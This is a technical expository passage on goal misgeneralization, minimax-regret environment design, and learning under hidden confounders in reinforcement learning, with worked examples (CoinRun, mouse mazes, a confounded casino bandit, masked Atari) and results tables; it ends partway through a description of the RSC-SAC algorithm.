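The proxy "go to the wall at the end" fits the training levels as well as "go right" does. To test which one the agent followed, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it passed through and kept going right. The training algorithm also produces a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. The same training run thus produced two wrong proxies for reward, with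 the agent moving right and the critic valuing positions near the wall.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses "goal-environment ambiguity" for environments in which two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere, and proves that training in such an environment may produce goal misgeneralization. Predicting which goal an agent will learn is harder. In another experiment by Langosco and colleagues, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze was then given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape.

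Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite tendency, with shape generally influencing agents' choices more than colour. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, some of them on two objects in succession, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. A single score per object predicted which of two objects an agent would prefer in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second, even when they were no longer rewarded. The two studies used different objects and mazes, so they don't contradict each other, but it isn't safe to assume that agents generally prefer shape.

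### A needless question

Goal misgeneralization can occur without a maze, or even reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt containing ten sample dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the unknown values before answering.

Gopher did well on expressions with one or three unknowns, but it tended to ask a question even when there were none. Given 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was, and answered 8 after the user replied "6". According to the prompt, the computer gives the value when it knows all the variables, but asking at least one question first was also consistent with all ten samples. It is debatable whether this habit is a goal, and "shortcut" would describe it just as well. As in CoinRun, though, one feature never varied in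 the examples, since there was always something to ask about, and asking became part of what the model did.

### Average return and worst-case regret

Randomising two per cent of the levels in CoinRun helped so much because the researchers knew which feature to randomise. If nobody knows what the proxy is, one remedy is to let an adversary choose the training levels by searching for ones where the agent does much worse than it could.

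A level θ is one particular configuration of the environment. Write V(π, θ) for the expected total reward, or return, of policy π in that level. Standard training draws levels from a fixed distribution Λ and looks for the policy with the highest average return:

max over π of E_{θ∼Λ}[V(π, θ)]

Regret is the gap between the best achievable reward in an environment and the reward the agent gets:

G(π, θ) = max over π′ of V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

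Minimax expected regret training looks for the policy whose regret is lowest under the distribution of levels that is worst for it:

min over π of max over Λ′ of E_{θ∼Λ′}[G(π, θ)]

The inner maximum is the adversary's choice. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the adversary can maximize average regret by putting all the weight on the level with the most regret.

In one example, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A coin is at the right-hand end in 99% of training levels and at the left-hand end in the other 1%. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 1, however long the agent takes.

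| Policy | Return, coin on right | Return, coin on left | Average return in training | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the coin | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Go to the coin, but fail in 2% of attempts | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| Always go right | 1 | 0 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Always go left | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |

Always going right loses only 0.01 on average. This beats a policy that looks for the coin but is slightly clumsy, so an agent partway through learning to find coins would improve its average by always going right instead. Regret reverses the ranking, with 0.02 for the clumsy policy and 1 for always going right. An adversary facing the agent that always goes right will put the coin on the left every time, and the agent will earn nothing until it changes.

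If the agent overreacts and always goes left, the adversary switches to the level with the coin on the right. Choosing at random doesn't solve the problem either. If the agent goes right with probability p regardless of what it sees, its regret is 1 − p when the coin is on the right and p when it is on the left, so the larger of the two is at least 0.5. Only a policy that responds to the coin's position can reduce the largest regret to zero.

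An adversary that looks for levels with a low return works badly because it favours unsolvable ones. If the coin in one level is behind a solid wall, every policy gets 0 there, so a return-minimising adversary would choose that level forever and the agent would learn nothing. A regret-maximising adversary would ignore the level, because no policy could do better and the regret is therefore 0. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried a return-minimising adversary in a maze game in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In most runs, about 80% of the levels it collected were unsolvable, compared with 18% of ordinary training levels, and the agents failed even at the ordinary task.

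### What the theorems guarantee

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove one theorem about each kind of training. Both concern separating levels, where at least one policy that is best for the proxy falls more than some amount C short of the best return for the intended goal. In all other levels, every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. Separating levels make up a share α of training and a larger share β of deployment. Real training runs don't find the exact optimum, so the theorems apply to any policy within a small distance ε of it.

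The first theorem assumes that returns lie between 0 and 1. If α is no larger than ε, then some policy within ε of the best average return in training pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment and falls more than βC short of the best return there. This is because a policy that pursues the proxy loses nothing in the ordinary levels and at most 1 in each separating level, so its average loss in training is at most α. In the corridor, if training only has to come within 0.01 of the optimum, it can produce an agent that always goes right. The theorem shows only that this outcome is possible, and whether it happens depends on which policy is easier to learn.

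The second theorem states that any policy within ε of the minimax expected regret is also within ε of the best return in deployment, whatever the mix of levels there. The proof has three steps:

1. The policy can see the whole level, so some policy plays every level optimally and has zero regret everywhere.
2. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero, and a policy within ε of it has a regret of at most ε in every level.
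3. Deployment is a mixture of those levels, so the average regret there is also at most ε.

The proof does not depend on the proxy. Minimax regret requires near-optimal play in every level, which rules out a wrong goal and every other serious fault. The theorem is correct, but the whole difficulty then lies in reaching the objective. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) gives a related guarantee that the agent will solve every solvable level if the agent and the adversary have reached an equilibrium, where neither could gain by changing its own strategy alone. The guarantee does not ensure that training reaches this equilibrium.

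Three assumptions matter in practice. The adversary must be able to choose every deployment level. The reward must be correct in the separating levels, which are the unusual cases where a designer is most likely to have got it wrong. The adversary must also find the true maximum, although falling short by η only weakens the bound from ε to ε + η.

The agent must also see everything relevant about the level, and in the lamp room it doesn't. The best policy opens the door when the lamp is lit under the original wiring and when it is dark under the reversed wiring, earning an average of 0.07 per round in either case. If the agent can't tell which wiring it faces, its minimax-regret policy is to leave the door shut, which earns 0.07 less per round than the best policy for either wiring. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their theorem to such cases by loosening the bound to allow for regret that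 no policy can avoid.

Unavoidable regret can also disrupt training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) point out in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that once the agent reaches the lowest regret bound it can, the adversary samples only levels where regret can't fall any further. Learning then stagnates, even if the agent could still improve on other levels. They propose a refined objective to deal with this.

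### Three mouse mazes

To test real algorithms, Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three games in which a mouse moves through a 13 × 13 maze. They varied the share of separating levels in the supply of training levels from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested each trained agent on separating levels.

| Game | Ordinary levels | Separating levels | Random sampling fails below |
|---|---|---|---|
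| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | about 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish placed separately | about 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | about 10% |

In the first two games, the mouse earns a reward only for the cheese. In the third, it earns a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up a key. Collecting keys is therefore a good proxy when keys are scarce but wastes time when they are plentiful.

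The last column refers to domain randomization, the standard method, which draws every training level at random from the supply. Its agents were still competent below these thresholds. They did well in ordinary levels, and in separating levels they went efficiently to the corner or the dish. The thresholds vary a good deal, and the 2% that helped so much in CoinRun would have been too little in two of these games.

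Cheese on a Dish also shows how the availability of a cue affects which goal the agent learns. The agent's input gave the cheese's position once and the dish's position six times. When the input gave the dish's position only once, domain randomization became fairly robust even with few separating levels. The extra copies added no information, but they made domain randomization much more likely to fail.

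Two other methods let an adversary choose the levels:

- Robust prioritized level replay (PLR) draws levels from the same supply, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps a store of those with the highest estimates. The agent trains only on levels from the store.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random changes to stored levels and keeps the altered versions if their regret is high. In the main experiments it could move walls or the mouse's starting position but could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one.

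Each method needs the best achievable return in a level to calculate regret. One version of the experiment estimated this return as the highest achieved in any earlier attempt at that level. Another computed it exactly with a program written for the game.

As the theory predicts, the adversaries usually found the rare separating levels and used them far more often than random sampling would. In Cheese in the Corner, all the regret-based methods still produced agents that went for the cheese when only 1% of the supplied levels were separating, and some did so with a smaller share. ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with estimated regret was the weakest regret-based method overall.

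These runs took about twice as much computing time as domain randomization in the two cheese games, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues used Cheese on a Dish to test whether domain randomization just needed longer training. Longer training did make it work when 0.1% of levels were separating. With fewer separating levels, even 1.5 billion steps did not match the performance that most regret-based methods had reached within 200 million.

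Some agents trained with regret-based methods were robust on average but still had blind spots. When the researchers moved the cheese to each of 122 positions in one Cheese in the Corner maze, these agents failed to get it when it was in certain squares. A true minimax-regret policy would have no blind spots, since its regret has to be low in every level.

### When the regret estimate is wrong

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The corridor shows how this can happen. An agent that always goes right has never collected the left-hand coin, so its highest recorded return and its current return on that level are both 0. The estimated regret is the difference between them, which is 0, although the true regret is 1. A single chance visit to the left-hand end would correct the estimate, but without it the adversary discards the only level that would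 have exposed the proxy.

Such luck is common when the task is to bump into a piece of cheese. A high score with ten keys and three chests is much less likely to happen by chance, because the mouse has to find the few chests quickly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues think ACCEL's greater freedom was then a disadvantage, because the adversary used it to follow the biased estimates further. The exact calculation avoided the problem, but it had to compare 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests for every level, and an equivalent calculation would be impossible for a household robot.

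*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews several other estimates and their weaknesses. PAIRED trains a second agent and treats its return as the best achievable, so the estimate is bad if that agent gets no learning signal. FARR trains a fresh policy for every level it assesses, which gives better estimates but takes so much compute that it can assess only a few levels. *TRACED* (2025) adds a term for errors in predicting what happens next in the environment and proves that, with the right weight, this tightens the worst-case error bound. But the estimator in Keys and Chests failed because the agent had never seen a good performance, which is as much a problem with exploration as with how the estimate is calculated.

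### Levels the generator cannot produce

An adversary can select only from the levels it is given or can create. When the supply contained no separating levels, the main version of ACCEL failed, as the other methods did. A version that could also move the cheese, or change the numbers of keys and chests, created separating levels and prevented goal misgeneralization even then. This is encouraging for anyone with a flexible level generator, but a designer still has to include the position of the cheese among the things that can change. In the original CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so no adversary choosing among those levels could expose an agent that ignores the coin.

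The designer does not have to identify the proxy in advance, which is the main advantage over randomising one suspected feature. The relevant feature only has to be able to vary. Shah and colleagues argue that even this is hard to achieve outside a game, because many features stay fixed throughout training without anybody noticing. Their example is a scheduling assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic that keeps booking restaurants after the pandemic has begun.

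The separating levels don't have to cover every possible change. Shah and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level, and these agents then found coins placed anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues trained agents in mazes with the cheese placed at random within a region around one corner, the agents kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large.

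If no level available before deployment separates the intended goal from the wrong ones, the agent needs another source of information about the intended goal. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) studies a CoinRun agent that can ask a supervisor for help. The paper compares methods by how often the agent gets the coin for a given amount of help, because helping takes up the supervisor's time.

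Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with random coin positions, without any reward. Their algorithm then proposed two candidate rewards, in effect one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by comparing two pictures. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, up from 59.13%. The algorithm is a company's proprietary product, and the paper tests it only on this game. It also needs access to levels where the coin has already moved, though not to the reward in them, so it can't help before then.

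## Hidden causes that steer both the choice and the payoff

The agent could see the lamp, the dashboard light and the coin, but its own choices can also mislead it when a hidden variable influences both those choices and the rewards it receives. Schulte and Poupart argue that online learning is causal, but they exclude this possibility by assuming that the agent has access to the causes of its own actions. People often lack that access, and so does a learner that studies the records of someone who could see more than it can.

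### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) describes an imaginary casino with two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino has discovered that it can predict which machine a gambler will play from whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines' lights are blinking. Each has a 50% chance of being true, independent of the other. Sober gamblers choose M1 when the lights are off and M2 when they are blinking, and drunk gamblers do the opposite. None of the gamblers knows about these influences.

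The machines have sensors and adjust their payouts to exploit the habit. The table gives the chance of winning, with the gambler's natural choice in bold.

| Gambler | Lights | M1 | M2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | **0.10** | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | 0.50 | **0.10** |
| Drunk | Off | 0.40 | **0.20** |
| Drunk | Blinking | **0.20** | 0.40 |

The four rows are equally likely. Somebody who watches the casino floor sees each machine only in the two rows where gamblers choose it:

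P(win | M1) = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

P(win | M2) = (0.10 + 0.20) / 2 = 0.15

A government inspector who sends gamblers to a machine at random gets all four rows:

P(win | do(M1)) = (0.10 + 0.50 + 0.40 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.30

P(win | do(M2)) = (0.50 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.40) / 4 = 0.30

In the story, the law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. The casino passes a properly randomised inspection but pays its ordinary customers half the legal minimum.

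Now suppose a gambler who is about to play M1 plays M2 instead. Gamblers are drawn to M1 only in the first and last rows, where M2 pays 0.50 and 0.40, so switching wins 45% of the time. Switching from M2 to M1 also wins (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 45% of the time. Going against the first inclination therefore triples the chance of winning. No strategy could do better, even with full knowledge of the lights and the drinks, because in every row the better machine is the one the gambler is not drawn to.

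### Why a standard algorithm keeps losing

The casino is a variant of the multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, whose payouts it doesn't know at first. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl ran four standard bandit algorithms on it. All four chose the better machine about half the time, which is what chance would give, and did not improve with practice.

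The algorithm chooses a machine without regard to the gambler's inclination, so its plays of each machine are spread evenly over the four rows. Its estimates settle at 0.30 for both machines, which is correct, as Schulte and Poupart would expect. But the inclination was the only available evidence about the hidden variables. Because the algorithm doesn't use it, it earns 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15 less per play than the best strategy, however long it plays.

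The standard rule is to choose the action a that maximises

E[Y | do(X = a)]

where Y is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose the regret decision criterion instead, which is to choose the a that maximises

E[Y_{X←a} | X = x]

x is the machine the player is about to play, and Y_{X←a} is what the player would win by playing a. The quantity is counterfactual when a differs from x. For example, if x is M1 and a is M2, it concerns what M2 would pay in the situations that lead people to play M1. Under the criterion, a player drawn to M1 compares 0.15 for staying with 0.45 for switching.

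A learner can estimate these values by interrupting the player just before the play, recording the intended machine, and then choosing a machine at random. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, by Bareinboim and colleagues, turns this into a two-phase trial. The learner first chooses at random for a fixed number of plays, then always picks the machine that did best for the player's current intention.

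Causal Thompson sampling learns and earns at the same time. Ordinary Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution for the payout of each machine, based on its wins and losses so far. Before each play, it draws one number from each distribution and plays the machine with the highest. The causal version works as follows:

1. It starts with the payouts observed on the casino floor, which already show what following an inclination earns.
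2. At each play it observes the intended machine, and looks up the records for that intention only.
3. It compares the estimated payouts of following and opposing the intention, and reduces the draw for the option that looks worse. The larger the difference, the greater the reduction.
4. It plays the machine with the highest draw and adds the result to the record for that pair of intended and actual machines.

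The simulation compared three algorithms over 1,000 plays and averaged the results over 1,000 repetitions. One was ordinary Thompson sampling, which took the intention as an extra input but omitted steps 1 and 3. Regret here is the total shortfall against a player who can see the hidden variables.

| Algorithm | Regret, greedy casino | Regret, second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
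| Thompson sampling given the intention | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

A wrong choice in the greedy casino lowers the payoff by 0.30 on average, so these totals correspond to roughly 500, 37 and 3 wrong choices in 1,000 plays. Most of the gain comes from taking account of the intention. Much of the further drop from 11.03 to 0.94 comes from the head start, because only the causal version used the casino-floor data.

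In the second casino, gamblers who follow their inclination win 40% of the time on M1 and 15% on M2, so an observer would recommend M1. When gamblers are randomly assigned to machines, they win 35% of the time on M1 and 37.5% on M2, so an inspector would recommend M2. The best strategy is again for gamblers to always play the machine they aren't drawn to, which wins 60% of the time for those drawn to M1 and 30% for those drawn to M2.

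### Can the learner get at the intention?

Peer reviewers for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that accepted the paper, liked the idea but doubted how much it added. One wrote that if the learner can observe the intention, this is "just" a contextual bandit, the familiar problem in which the learner sees some relevant information before choosing. The researchers agreed that a contextual algorithm would work and called this the essence of their proposal. They claimed two contributions as new, the distinction between intended and executed actions and the use of easily collected observational data to speed up learning. That seems fair. The algorithm is a modest change to a known one, but a designer who thought only in terms of payouts per machine would have no reason to record the intention.

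Another reviewer asked what happens if the intention has nothing to do with the payout. Bareinboim and colleagues later proved that the best policy that uses the intention is never worse than the best one that ignores it, because the learner can always disregard the intention, and that the two are equally good when there is no hidden confounder. The proof covers only the best policies, and finding one takes longer when the learner has to keep separate records for each intention.

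With only two machines, the learner doesn't even need to record intentions. Half of all gamblers are drawn to M1, and they win 15% of the time there. If v is what M1 would pay the other half, the results of the randomised trial must satisfy

0.30 = 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × v

so v = 0.45. With three machines, the same equation has two unknowns, one for the people drawn to each of the other machines, and it no longer has a single solution. Observation and ordinary experiments are then not enough, and the learner has to intercept intentions.

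The reviewers considered it a strong assumption that anybody could learn what an agent intends to do before it acts. The researchers answered that one need only interrupt a reasoning agent before it acts. *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (Skalnes, 2022) gives the example of a computer in a steering wheel that senses which way the driver is about to turn and can override the choice. This works if the sensing is accurate and road conditions don't change in the meantime. A sequence of choices is harder. If the computer has changed the driver's turn signal, the driver's next movement of the wheel may be a response to that change, so it doesn't show what the driver would have done if left alone. Skalnes leaves open how to recover the full counterfactual in such cases.

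The rule also works only if the inclination keeps arising in the same way. Gamblers who have learned to switch might come to feel drawn to the better machine from the start. If they then applied the rule again, they would switch back to the machine that pays 0.15. The danger is smaller when one system forms the intention and another decides whether to override it. Bareinboim and colleagues conclude that an automated system that replaces a human decision-maker entirely can do worse than one that treats the person's intended decision as evidence.

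In *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016) raise a more serious objection from medicine. Overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical, so the data the criterion needs may not exist. They suggest using compliance instead, meaning whether patients do what the algorithm recommends. Compliance is easier to observe but less informative, because a patient who takes a recommended treatment might have taken it anyway.

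Compliance data can also mislead. Suppose a treatment makes everybody slightly worse off. Rich patients, who are healthier to begin with, always take it, and poor patients take it only when a doctor recommends it. An algorithm that attributes each result to the treatment the patient actually took compares a treated group that includes all the rich with an untreated group that is entirely poor. If there are enough rich patients, the harmful treatment looks beneficial, and the algorithm keeps recommending it.

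Della Penna and colleagues therefore run three bandit algorithms that assign credit in different ways, and a fourth that learns which of them to rely on. One of the three ignores compliance, which preserves the usual regret guarantee. In simulations based on the International Stroke Trial, the best version of this method achieved 9.2 more survivals than random assignment, compared with 7.9 for the best algorithm that ignored compliance. *Thompson Sampling for Noncompliant Bandits* (Stirn and Jebara, 2018) addresses the case where the learner never observes which action a person took and has to infer it. These methods ease the problem but don't supply the missing counterfactual.

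The evidence for the criterion still comes mostly from simulations. *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) notes that causal Thompson sampling solved a toy example but had not been validated on a realistic dataset. Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim had already developed an improved version that combined observational, experimental and counterfactual data in *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (2017), but they also tested it in simulations. The casino example shows that the effect is possible and can be large, but not how often people's inclinations carry this much information about their circumstances.

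### Learning from a demonstrator who sees more

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts how econometricians and reinforcement learning researchers approach data. Econometricians usually work with records of other people's choices and expect that hidden causes of the outcome also influenced those choices. Reinforcement learning researchers usually control the simulator and can try any action, but they lose that advantage when an agent learns from recorded demonstrations.

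The imitators in de Haan et al. failed because they received an input that the expert hadn't needed. The opposite mismatch arises when the demonstrator acts on information that the learner never gets. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) created this mismatch in twelve Atari games. The demonstrator, a strong pre-trained agent, saw the whole screen. The learner received the demonstrator's actions and rewards but saw a partly masked screen, both while learning and while playing.

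In Pong, the mask hid the score and the opponent's paddle. The demonstrator tended to hit the ball towards the centre only when the opponent was in a corner and couldn't reach it. Suppose the opponent is in a corner half the time, and a centre shot wins the point in 90% of those cases and 10% of the others. In the demonstrations, centre shots succeed 90% of the time. A learner that can't see the opponent and always shoots at the centre will succeed only 50% of the time.

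Deep Q-learning, the method behind the DQN agents in the earlier Atari tests, trains a network to estimate the value of each action in each situation, which is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then plays as well as possible. The network learns this value from the reward and the next situation that followed the action in the data. In the Pong example, it would therefore learn the incorrect 90% figure, and more demonstrations would only reinforce the error.

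The learner can't calculate the 50% either, because it has no record of centre shots against a well-placed opponent. But it can work out a range. If the demonstrator takes action x with probability P(x), and rewards lie between a and b, then

P(x) · E[Y | x] + (1 − P(x)) · a ≤ E[Y | do(x)] ≤ P(x) · E[Y | x] + (1 − P(x)) · b

When the demonstrator took the action, its reward is in the records. The remaining cases count as the worst possible reward in the lower bound and the best possible reward in the upper bound. If the demonstrator shoots at the centre half the time, the lower bound for a centre shot is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45, just below the true 0.50.

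Causal-DQN, the method of Li and colleagues, extends the lower bound to a whole game. Let L(s, x) be the bound on the value of action x in situation s, R(s, x) the average recorded reward, and γ the discount on later rewards. Then

L(s, x) = P(x | s) · [R(s, x) + γ · E(max over x′ of L(s′, x′))] + (1 − P(x | s)) · [a + γ · min over s′ of max over x′ of L(s′, x′)]

The first bracket is the ordinary calculation, averaged over the next situations s′ in the records. The second combines the lowest possible reward with the worst situation the agent could land in. In practice, each recorded step updates the estimates for all actions, using the ordinary update for the action the demonstrator took and the worst-case update for the rest. The algorithm finds the "worst situation" by sampling situations at random and taking the one with the lowest estimated value.

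Li and colleagues compared this with DQN trained on the same masked demonstrations and with DQN that learned by playing the masked game. Each agent trained for a million steps, and the scores are averages over five runs.

| Game | Demonstrator, full screen | DQN, own play | DQN, demonstrations | Causal-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amidar | 232 | 44 | 38 | 283 |
| Asterix | 3,081 | 650 | 429 | 2,587 |
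| Boxing | 89.0 | −0.6 | −9.8 | 71.5 |
| Breakout | 219 | 2 | 1 | 131 |
| Chopper Command | 1,280 | 1,192 | 1,076 | 1,658 |
| Gopher | 5,481 | 289 | 752 | 7,327 |
| Kung-Fu Master | 35,400 | 12,416 | 13,674 | 44,196 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,317 | 1,192 | 882 | 1,748 |
| Pong | 20.8 | −20.8 | −20.8 | 21.0 |
| Q*bert | 4,421 | 323 | 209 | 4,459 |
| Road Runner | 16,561 | 1,154 | 1,168 | 27,414 |
| Seaquest | 1,412 | 237 | 282 | 980 |

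Causal-DQN beat both versions of DQN in every game, as well as a third version with a memory for past frames. It outscored the demonstrator in seven games, though only barely in Pong and Q*bert. In Gopher, where a farmer protects carrots from a burrowing animal, the demonstrator followed the gopher's movements underground. The mask hid the tunnel, and Causal-DQN learned to wait near the centre and move when the gopher started digging its way out, which worked better than following it.

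These results don't isolate the effect of confounding. Even when nothing is hidden, DQN often fails on data from a demonstrator because it overestimates the value of actions the demonstrator rarely tried. The main comparison doesn't include DQN trained on the same demonstrations with the full screen visible, which would be a natural control, or a learner that simply copies the demonstrator. The worst-case calculation favours actions the demonstrator took often, so part of Causal-DQN's success may come from staying close to a good player's choices.

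The choice of masks also made the problem easier. Li and colleagues masked parts of the screen that the demonstrator attended to but didn't need for winning, so a good policy for the masked game existed. DQN could find it by playing, and its scores usually began to rise after about three million steps. The theory behind the bound also assumes that the hidden factor is redrawn at every step, but the opponent's paddle in Pong starts each frame where it was in the last. The formal guarantee doesn't strictly cover the experiment, even though the method worked there.

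### What the learner can recover

A lower bound protects the learner from relying on an action that only looked good in the demonstrator's hands, but it doesn't necessarily lead to the best action. In the clinic described earlier, the recorded recovery rates were 0% for the oldest fifth of patients and 37.5% for everybody else, who received a different treatment. Applying the bounds to those records gives:

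| Treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound | True recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given to the oldest fifth | 0 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Given to everybody else | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

A cautious learner would choose the second treatment, because at least 30% of patients will recover with it. The first is better, but the records can't establish that because the ranges of possible recovery rates overlap. Records from more patients treated under the same policy wouldn't narrow the ranges, because their width depends on how often the physicians chose the other treatment.

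If the learner can experiment, the upper bounds show where an experiment might be useful. In the clinic, they point to the first treatment, which could cure up to 80% of patients, and a trial would then reveal that it cures 40%. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (Juliani, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) uses this idea to train simulated robots. In one task, the demonstrations come from a hopping robot that senses all its joints, while the learner can't sense its thigh angle. Without that angle, a standard algorithm reached less than half the performance it achieved with full information.

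The researchers used the demonstrations to calculate an upper bound on the value of each situation, and gave the learner a bonus for moving towards situations with higher bounds. The bonus has a form that doesn't change which policy is best. Across several tasks, this worked better than learning without a bonus or with bonuses from methods that ignore confounding. Their implementation only approximates the bound, because it assumes the demonstrator is competent and replaces some of the maximisation in the formula with an average over the demonstrator's actions.

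In the casino, a learner that only watches can place the payout of either machine between 0.075 and 0.575. With random assignment it learns that the payout is 0.30, and by recording intentions it discovers the 0.45 that gamblers would get by switching machines. It still can't tell whether a particular gambler is drunk, because a gambler drawn to M1 may be sober with the lights off or drunk with them blinking. In the original casino this doesn't matter, since M2 is the better machine in both cases. But suppose the casino swapped the two payouts for drunk gamblers at blinking machines. For people drawn to M1, switching would then win (0.50 + 0.20) / 2 = 35% of the time and staying (0.10 + 0.40) / 2 = 25%. Someone who could see whether the gambler was drunk would win 45% of the time, but a learner that knew only the gambler's inclination could not do better than 35%.

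## Hidden causes that tie features of the world together

In the casino, hidden factors influenced the gamblers' choices. A hidden factor can also mislead an agent without influencing its choices, by making two features of the environment vary together. Suppose a self-driving car trains in a city where traffic is heavy by day and light at night. Both light and traffic follow a daily routine of sunlight and human activity that the car doesn't observe, and neither causes the other. The car can learn to treat darkness as a sign of an empty road, and then fail on a night when a big event fills the streets.

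As in the lamp room, being free to choose its actions is little help to an agent here. *Seeing Is Not Believing* points out that an agent can intervene on its own steering and braking without removing the correlation between two parts of what it observes.

### A decision process with a hidden cause

Reinforcement learning usually describes an environment as a Markov decision process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. A state here is a list of numbers, such as the brightness, the amount of traffic and the car's own speed. The state-confounded version adds a hidden variable c. At each step t:

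1. c_t takes a random value, with probabilities given by a fixed distribution Pᶜ.
2. Each number i in the next state follows its own rule, which depends on the current state s_t, the action a_t and c_t.
3. The agent receives a reward that depends on s_t and a_t but not directly on c_t.

Because the same c_t enters every rule in step 2, two numbers can be correlated without either influencing the other. Averaging over c_t turns the process into an ordinary one, so an agent that trains under a single Pᶜ can't tell from its data whether there is a hidden cause.

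The robust version looks for the policy that earns the most under the worst distribution of the hidden cause:

max over π of min over P of V(π, P)

V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π when the hidden cause c follows P, and P can be any distribution within a distance σ of Pᶜ. As in regret-based level selection, an imagined adversary picks the worst case, but here it can change only the hidden cause.

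### Why adding noise is not enough

Older robust methods also prepare for a worst case. Some add random noise to the state, and others allow any change in the transition probabilities up to a certain size. Neither approach distinguishes plausible changes from implausible ones.

Driving situations can be plotted with brightness on one axis and traffic on the other. Training covers two patches of this plot, one bright and busy and the other dark and quiet. Noise enlarges both patches equally in all directions. A little noise adds slightly dimmer busy roads but no dark, busy ones. Enough noise to add those also adds many situations that never occur, and a policy that has to handle all of them is too cautious. A change in the hidden cause, such as a night-time event, produces dark, busy roads directly.

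*Seeing Is Not Believing* supports this with a theorem. Episodes last T steps, with a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, so the highest possible total is T. The theorem compares policies by their worst-case totals over changes in the hidden cause. In some environments, the best policy against these changes earns at least T/8 more than the best policy against changes in the transition probabilities, whatever size of change the second policy prepares for.

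The proof uses an environment with four states: 00, 01, 10 and 11. The agent earns 1 per step in 00 and 11 and nothing in the other two. It starts in 00, and only its first action has any effect. After that it stays where it is.

| First action | c = 0 (always the case in training) | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Action 0 | Stays in 00, earns 1 per step | Moves to 10, earns nothing |
| Action 1 | Moves to 01, earns nothing | Moves to 11, earns 1 per step |

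Preparing for changes in the transition probabilities means assuming that either action may lead to a worthless state slightly more often. This assumption never makes action 1 look better than action 0, so the policy always takes action 0. If c is then 1 in three quarters of episodes, the policy earns 1 + (T − 1)/4 on average. A policy that chooses by coin flip earns an average of 1 + (T − 1)/2, whatever the value of c. With T = 100, the first policy averages 25.75 and the coin-flip policy averages 50.5.

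The theorem assumes that the learner knows what each action does when c = 1, which never happened in training. Without that knowledge, the learner couldn't see that a coin flip is best. The theorem also assumes a large shift. It covers every σ above 1/2, on a scale where 1 is the maximum, but the proof sets c to 1 three quarters of the time, which is possible only if σ is at least 3/4. With σ = 0.6 and T = 100, the gap in this environment is 9.9, less than the 12.5 the theorem guarantees. A different environment might prove the result for σ between 1/2 and 3/4. Even then, the theorem would show only what can happen in a constructed case, not how often real environments resemble it.

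### Training on recombined experience

In practice, nobody can list the values of a hidden cause or what each one would do. The training algorithm in *Seeing Is Not Believing*, RSC-SAC, approximates a change in the hidden cause by recombining states the agent has already seen. It builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous actions such as steering. It works as follows:

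1. The agent acts in the training environment and stores each transition, which consists of the state, the action, the reward and the next state.
2. For each update, the algorithm takes a batch of stored transitions and selects a share β of them to alter.
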